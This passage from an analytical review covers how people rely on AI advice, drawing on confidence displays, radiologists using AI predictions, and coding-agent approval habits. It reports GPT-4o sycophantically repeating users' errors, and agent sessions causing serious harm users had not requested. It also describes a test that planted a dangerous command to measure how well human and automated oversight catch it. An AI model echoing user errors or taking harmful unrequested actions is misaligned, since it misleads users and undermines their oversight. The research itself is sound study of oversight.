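A system could save users time by adding friction only when its confidence is low. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and that a low confidence score flags 70 of these along with 230 right ones. Checking only the flagged answers would cover 70% of the errors with 30% of the effort. Language models' confidence scores can now perform about this well. But 30 errors would remain among the 700 unflagged answers, and users might be less alert to them.

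Answering first can also make people hold on to their mistakes. In the three-stage puzzle experiment, each extra point of initial confidence on a five-point scale reduced the odds of switching to the AI's conflicting answer by 42%. This is reasonable if confident people are usually right, but not if they are overconfident.

When users tell a chatbot their first answer, its advice may repeat their errors. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026), 60 people ranked items by their usefulness in imagined survival situations, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o and then submitted a final version. People who began with worse rankings got worse advice, with one more wrong item for roughly every four in their first ranking. Final rankings were worse when the AI repeated more of a person's errors.

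When an AI is given the user's own answer or assumptions, its advice is no longer independent of the user's judgement, so agreement between them is weak evidence that the user is right. Training people to ask for criticism and leave their assumptions out of their prompts made GPT-4o less likely to put wrong items in the same positions as the user had, but did not reduce how many of the user's errors it repeated. An interface that asks users for a first answer could keep the advice independent by hiding that answer from the AI until it has given its advice.

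### Comparing the disclosures

The table compares these designs with the outcome feedback and accuracy records described earlier. The last column is partly a judgement, because few of the experiments varied how well users could assess the answers.

| Disclosure | What it reveals | Measured effect | Does it work if the user cannot judge the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome feedback | Whether past answers were right | People relied more on good advisers and less on bad ones | Yes, but only once outcomes are known |
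| Accuracy record | How often the system is right | Reliance followed the stated figure when people had no other feedback | Yes for overall reliance, but not for finding single errors |
| Numerical confidence | How likely this answer is to be right | More reliance at high confidence, but no gain in accuracy (Zhang and colleagues) | Yes, if the scores separate right from wrong and the user has a better alternative |
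| Wording matched to confidence | The same, in words | Better judgements of which answers were right, but no better final answers (Steyvers and colleagues) | Yes, on the same conditions |
| First-person hedges placed at random | Nothing about this answer | Wrong answers followed fell from 67% to 52% (*I’m Not Sure, But…*) | Only if the user can look the answer up |
| Explanation of an answer | Reasons that the user may be able to check | Accuracy rose from 49% to 73% on logic questions, with no gain on visual puzzles (Cohen and colleagues) | Doubtful, because it may persuade without informing |
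| Arguments for and against | Possible weaknesses in the answer | Wrong answers accepted fell from 54% to 47%, which could be chance (Palod and colleagues) | Possibly |
| List of inputs | What the algorithm has not considered | Errors fell by 25% (Balakrishnan and colleagues) | Yes, if the user knows something relevant that is not on the list |
| Answering first or asking for advice | Nothing about this answer | Less overreliance, at a cost in effort and satisfaction | Probably not, unless it leads the user to check elsewhere |

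## Evidence from professionals and from AI agents in use

Most participants in the experiments described so far were new to the task, the system or both, and few used the system for more than about an hour. Professionals know the work, and people who use one system for months see many more of its successes and failures. In a large experiment, radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight, as participants in laboratory experiments have also done. In records from a hospital system and from a coding agent, however, people relied on AI more over time, though we can't tell from either set of records how much of the extra reliance was justified.

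### Radiologists and an AI that outperforms most of them

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. For each condition, the radiologists gave the probability that the patient had it and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. In some cases they also saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and did not use clinical histories.

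The researchers ran the experiment in three ways:

- 159 radiologists read a different set of patients under each of the four conditions.
- 33 read the same 60 patients under every condition, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the AI's earlier predictions.
- 35 read 50 patients without the AI and then read them again with it.

Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so five experienced chest specialists also gave probabilities for every patient. A condition counted as present if the specialists' average probability was above 50%, so "accuracy" here means agreement with that panel. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its AUC was 0.85, compared with 0.88 for a statistical combination of its predictions and the radiologists' opinions.

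Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average, even though the predictions could have helped. Clinical histories, which the AI did not have, reduced the radiologists' errors by 4%. Bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference.

Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. The AI's predictions made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and less accurate when it was uncertain. They also improved accuracy among radiologists who had been unsure and reduced it among those who had been confident that the condition was absent. Extra information cannot make a Bayesian with correct beliefs less accurate on average, so the radiologists must have combined the evidence badly.

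### How the researchers built the Bayesian benchmark

A Bayesian radiologist would estimate the probability that a patient has a condition given both the radiologist's own impression and the AI's prediction. Researchers can't observe that impression directly, so Agarwal and colleagues used the probabilities that each radiologist had given for the same patient without the AI. They then fitted a machine-learning model to predict the panel's verdict from those probabilities, the AI's probabilities and the radiologist's identity, and used its output as the Bayesian belief.

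To measure how the radiologists' beliefs differed from this benchmark, they used a formula of the same kind as the quasi-Bayesian rule:

log of final odds = b × evidence from the AI + d × log of the radiologist's own odds

The AI's evidence is the logarithm of the factor by which its prediction should multiply the odds. For a Bayesian, b and d both equal 1, and a Bayesian would count as the AI's evidence only what it adds to the radiologist's own impression. The researchers estimated b at 0.26 and d at 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight and their own evidence nearly full weight. Kovach and colleagues found milder underweighting among people who judged ages from photographs.

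In the best-fitting version of the formula, radiologists also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray. Suppose 15% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance at 5%, while the AI puts it at 30%. If the radiologist treats the AI's figure as independent evidence, it multiplies the odds by 2.4. With the estimated weights, the radiologist's answer rises to about 9%. But the AI may have given 30% because of the same shadow, which the radiologist has already examined and judged harmless. If only 4% of past patients with this pair of estimates had the condition, the radiologist should have lowered the estimate.

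In the experiment, when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their estimates on average, although they should have lowered them according to the benchmark. The table groups the readings by how a person who wrongly assumed independence would respond. Error is the gap between the stated probability and the panel's verdict, which is coded as 0 or 1. The average error was about 0.22.

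| Effect of assuming independence | Share of readings | Change in error for a Bayesian | Actual change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, no further than a Bayesian | 25% | −0.208 | −0.095 |
| Right direction, but too far | 52% | −0.010 | +0.032 |
| Wrong direction | 23% | −0.085 | +0.042 |

These figures, weighted by how common each kind of reading was, imply that a Bayesian would have reduced the average error by about 0.08, or a third. The radiologists' errors barely changed. Underweighting alone cannot explain the harm, because someone who moves too little in the right direction still improves. Explaining it requires the double counting that Amin and colleagues describe in theory.

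The benchmark is demanding because it draws on thousands of readings for which the panel's verdict was known, while the radiologists had seen only summaries of the AI's performance and 50 examples of its output. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists broke Bayes' rule or applied it with mistaken beliefs about the AI. The estimated sizes of the two mistakes also depend on the fitted model, which the researchers had not registered in advance. The harm from uncertain predictions was measured without that model, by directly comparing readings with and without the AI.

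### Dividing the cases instead of sharing them

If radiologists use predictions badly, a hospital might do better to give each case to either the AI or a radiologist. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to divide cases when checking for cloudy areas in the lung, assuming that a human reading costs $10. If missing a case costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost everything. If missing a case costs enough, radiologists should read 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. Bayesian radiologists would use the AI's predictions in most cases when a missed case was expensive.

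In a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025), Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol also call for separate roles. Rajpurkar, one of the researchers in the X-ray experiment, describes the profession as "stuck between distrust and dependence". The case for separation is weaker if training or experience can correct the mistakes, but an experiment of a few sessions could not test this.

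### Radiologists who used one tool for years

Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed a hospital system that introduced an AI tool for finding pulmonary embolisms (blood clots in the lungs). Their records cover 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists at eight sites, which adopted the tool between August 2019 and July 2022. When the tool detects a clot, it shows an orange alert and a picture of the suspicious area. The radiologist then decides what to report.

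Radiologists rejected about 30% of alerts in the first year and 12% by the second, and the rate then roughly levelled off. When the tool found no clot, they disagreed in only 2% to 3% of cases throughout. Rejections may have fallen because radiologists learned from patients' outcomes that the alerts were usually right, or because they slipped into deferring to the tool. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues add that hospitals' incentives, including fear of liability for a missed clot, may have encouraged agreement.

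Individual radiologists had few cases to learn from. While the tool was in use, the median radiologist signed about five of these scans a month, and the tool flagged about 11% of scans, or roughly seven alerts a year for that radiologist. If a radiologist's prior belief about the tool carried as much weight as ten cases, it would still outweigh a full year of alerts. Radiologists could also have learned from colleagues' experience, but changes in the tool's interface, the staff and the patients could have contributed to the fall in rejections too. The first year included the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, when the number of scans fell.

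The fall is harder to interpret because the researchers saw no discernible change in the share of scans with a diagnosed clot, which varied between 7% and 14% from month to month. If radiologists had simply begun to accept alerts they would earlier have rejected, that share should have risen by about 2 percentage points (18% of 11%). A different mix of patients may have hidden such a rise, or the tool may have raised fewer doubtful alerts.

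Acceptance rates are also a poor measure of how carefully radiologists considered the alerts. The researchers recorded how often each radiologist moved the cursor over the alert's picture before signing the report.

| Group of radiologists | Alerts they looked at this way | Alerts they agreed with |
|---|---|---|
| Least engaged quarter | 8% | 81% |
| Second quarter | 18% | 88% |
| Third quarter | 26% | 91% |
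| Most engaged quarter | 45% | 81% |

The least and most engaged radiologists agreed with the tool equally often. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the least engaged ignored alerts and relied on their own judgement, while the most engaged examined the evidence and found reasons to disagree with the tool. Nobody recorded the radiologists' opinions before the alerts, so their agreement with the tool is an imperfect measure of how much they relied on it.

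Follow-up scans are only a rough check on whether the radiologist or the tool was right, because few patients returned and a patient's condition can change within a month. Among patients who returned within 30 days after a radiologist had rejected an alert, both the tool and the radiologist found a clot on the follow-up scan in 31% of cases, and neither did in 65%.

Reliance can fall as well as grow with use. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) measured how often experts accepted AI advice on questions they had first answered wrongly. When experts received continuous advice, acceptance fell from 57% to 41% over time. When the AI sometimes withheld its advice, acceptance rose from 61% to 67%. Withholding some advice may have persuaded experts that the rest was worth considering. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*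 (2026) describes a field study by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI, although they recognised its imperfections.

### Coding agents: fewer approvals, more interruptions

Software developers who work with AI agents must repeatedly decide how closely to supervise them. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, reads files, edits code and runs commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), it originally asked for approval before every file change and command by default. Users could also choose to approve everything automatically.

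In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between the user's instruction and its next stop.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. Part of the rise in interruptions could come from automatic approval itself, since people who approve each action can refuse one without interrupting. But if sessions have similar numbers of turns, this would explain the whole rise only if people interrupted about 21% of turns in automatically approved sessions and 1% in the others. Experienced users may also set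 harder tasks, which need more human input.

Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than mistakes. The most common reason, in 32% of interruptions, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users interrupted fewer than 10% of turns. The published figures do not compare interruptions with errors, so they cannot show whether users' reliance is calibrated.

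### Selection, product changes and better models

Anthropic's results, published on 18 February 2026, cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day and probably differed from the typical new user from the start.

This kind of selection could produce the whole increase even if no user's behavior changed. Suppose a quarter of new users are enthusiasts who approve everything automatically in half their sessions, while the others do so in a tenth of theirs. The average is 20%. If most of the others stop using the tool, so that enthusiasts make up three quarters of those who reach 750 sessions, the average becomes 40%. Anthropic could test this by checking how the people who reached 750 sessions behaved in their first 50.

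The people who keep using an agent may also be those it works best for. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used Claude to rate users' expertise in about 400,000 sessions. Each prompt from a novice led to about five actions by the agent, compared with about 12 for an expert. Novices' sessions reached verified success 15% of the time, while sessions rated intermediate or higher did so 28% to 33% of the time. If experts are more likely to keep using the product, experienced users will include people with good reason to give it more freedom.

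Some of the change over time may also come from the product's design. When the default is to approve each action, every new user starts there, and some may later discover a setting they would have preferred all along. Anthropic acknowledges this. In March 2026 it introduced "auto mode", in which an automated check blocks risky actions and lets others proceed, and in August it made this the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. Auto mode can't explain the February figures, which predate it. But figures from after August will be a weaker measure of users' trust, because people can now get automatic approval without choosing it.

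The models also improved during the period, so a user's 700th session probably ran on a better model than their first. Anthropic reports that, among its own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. A Bayesian user should give more freedom to a system that has become more reliable. But Anthropic notes that the longest turns lengthened smoothly, from under 25 minutes to over 45, without jumping when new models came out. Better models are therefore unlikely to be the only cause, though users may take weeks to discover what a new model can do, which would smooth out a jump.

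The work also changed. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, and the estimated value of the average task rose by 27%. Comparing the same people on similar tasks with the same model would remove much of this uncertainty. Without that comparison, the rise in automatic approval is good evidence of how heavy users behave but weak evidence that experience taught them to trust the agent.

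### Permission prompts, plans and a planted command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed before starting work. The high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness, because if one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of them. The rejection rate shows that the same product can get users to push back, although they may reject a plan because they want something different rather than because it contains an error.

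The difference may also arise because checking a plan is more useful than checking a permission prompt. If 39% of plans would otherwise waste ten minutes of work, spending a minute reading each plan saves 3.9 minutes of work on average. Most permission prompts concern routine commands, so reading one closely seldom changes anything. Many users had already stopped some prompts from appearing, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypassed all permission checks.

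To test whether people notice danger, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company for a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic's figures imply this breakdown:

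| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed. Their errors therefore overlapped with auto mode's, and adding human review would have caught just six more commands.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which suggests that repeated safe prompts make people less attentive. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who answered 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve from the beginning.

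Anthropic was comparing human review with its own product, in an announcement explaining why it was making that product the default. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, where a bad command could not damage anything of theirs, and people may be more careful with their own files. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the independent software developer Willison (2026) agrees that constant approval requests tire people out, but wants more independent confirmation of the company's wider security claims.

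Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. The tester experiment is better evidence on this point because it compared both kinds of review on the same commands.

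### When approving nearly everything is reasonable

The checking rule described earlier compares the time a check takes with the loss it is expected to prevent. Suppose a user starts with a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), and sees 50 safe prompts. The expected chance that the next command is dangerous is then 1 in 52. A check that catches every danger is therefore worthwhile if a dangerous command would destroy more than 52 times as much work as could be done in the time the check takes. For a ten-second check, that is about nine minutes of work. A deleted database would be a far greater loss, so 50 safe prompts are not enough reason to stop checking.

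The result changes with the user's prior, their experience and the quality of the check.

| User and check | Chance of danger | Smallest loss that justifies a ten-second check |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior, 50 safe prompts, perfect check | 1 in 52 | 9 minutes |
| Expects 1% danger, Beta(1, 99), 50 safe prompts, perfect check | 1 in 150 | 25 minutes |
| Uniform prior, 5,000 safe prompts, perfect check | 1 in 5,002 | 14 hours |
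| Uniform prior, 50 safe prompts, check that catches 5% | 1 in 52 | 2.9 hours |

Prompts count as safe only if the user would have noticed any harm, so 5,000 unread approvals may teach very little.

A user can also check some commands more carefully than others. Suppose 99% of commands are routine and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being dangerous, while the other 1% delete files or change live systems and each has a 1 in 100 chance. If approving a dangerous command would lose the user an hour, a perfect check saves an average of 0.04 seconds on a routine command and 36 seconds on a risky one. It therefore makes sense for the user to glance at routine commands before approving them and spend ten seconds on each risky one. Someone who did this and refused only the dangerous commands they found would still approve about 99.99% of prompts.

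Approving nearly everything is therefore reasonable when the commands are recognisably routine, mistakes are easy to reverse, or another safeguard catches most of the dangerous commands. Users are inattentive if they would give the same answer whatever the prompt contained. By that test, most of the paid testers were inattentive, because they approved the command even though it was clearly dangerous. They had little to lose, so close reading may not have been worth the effort. Developers working on live systems have more to lose, and Anthropic still recommends that they review high-stakes changes themselves.
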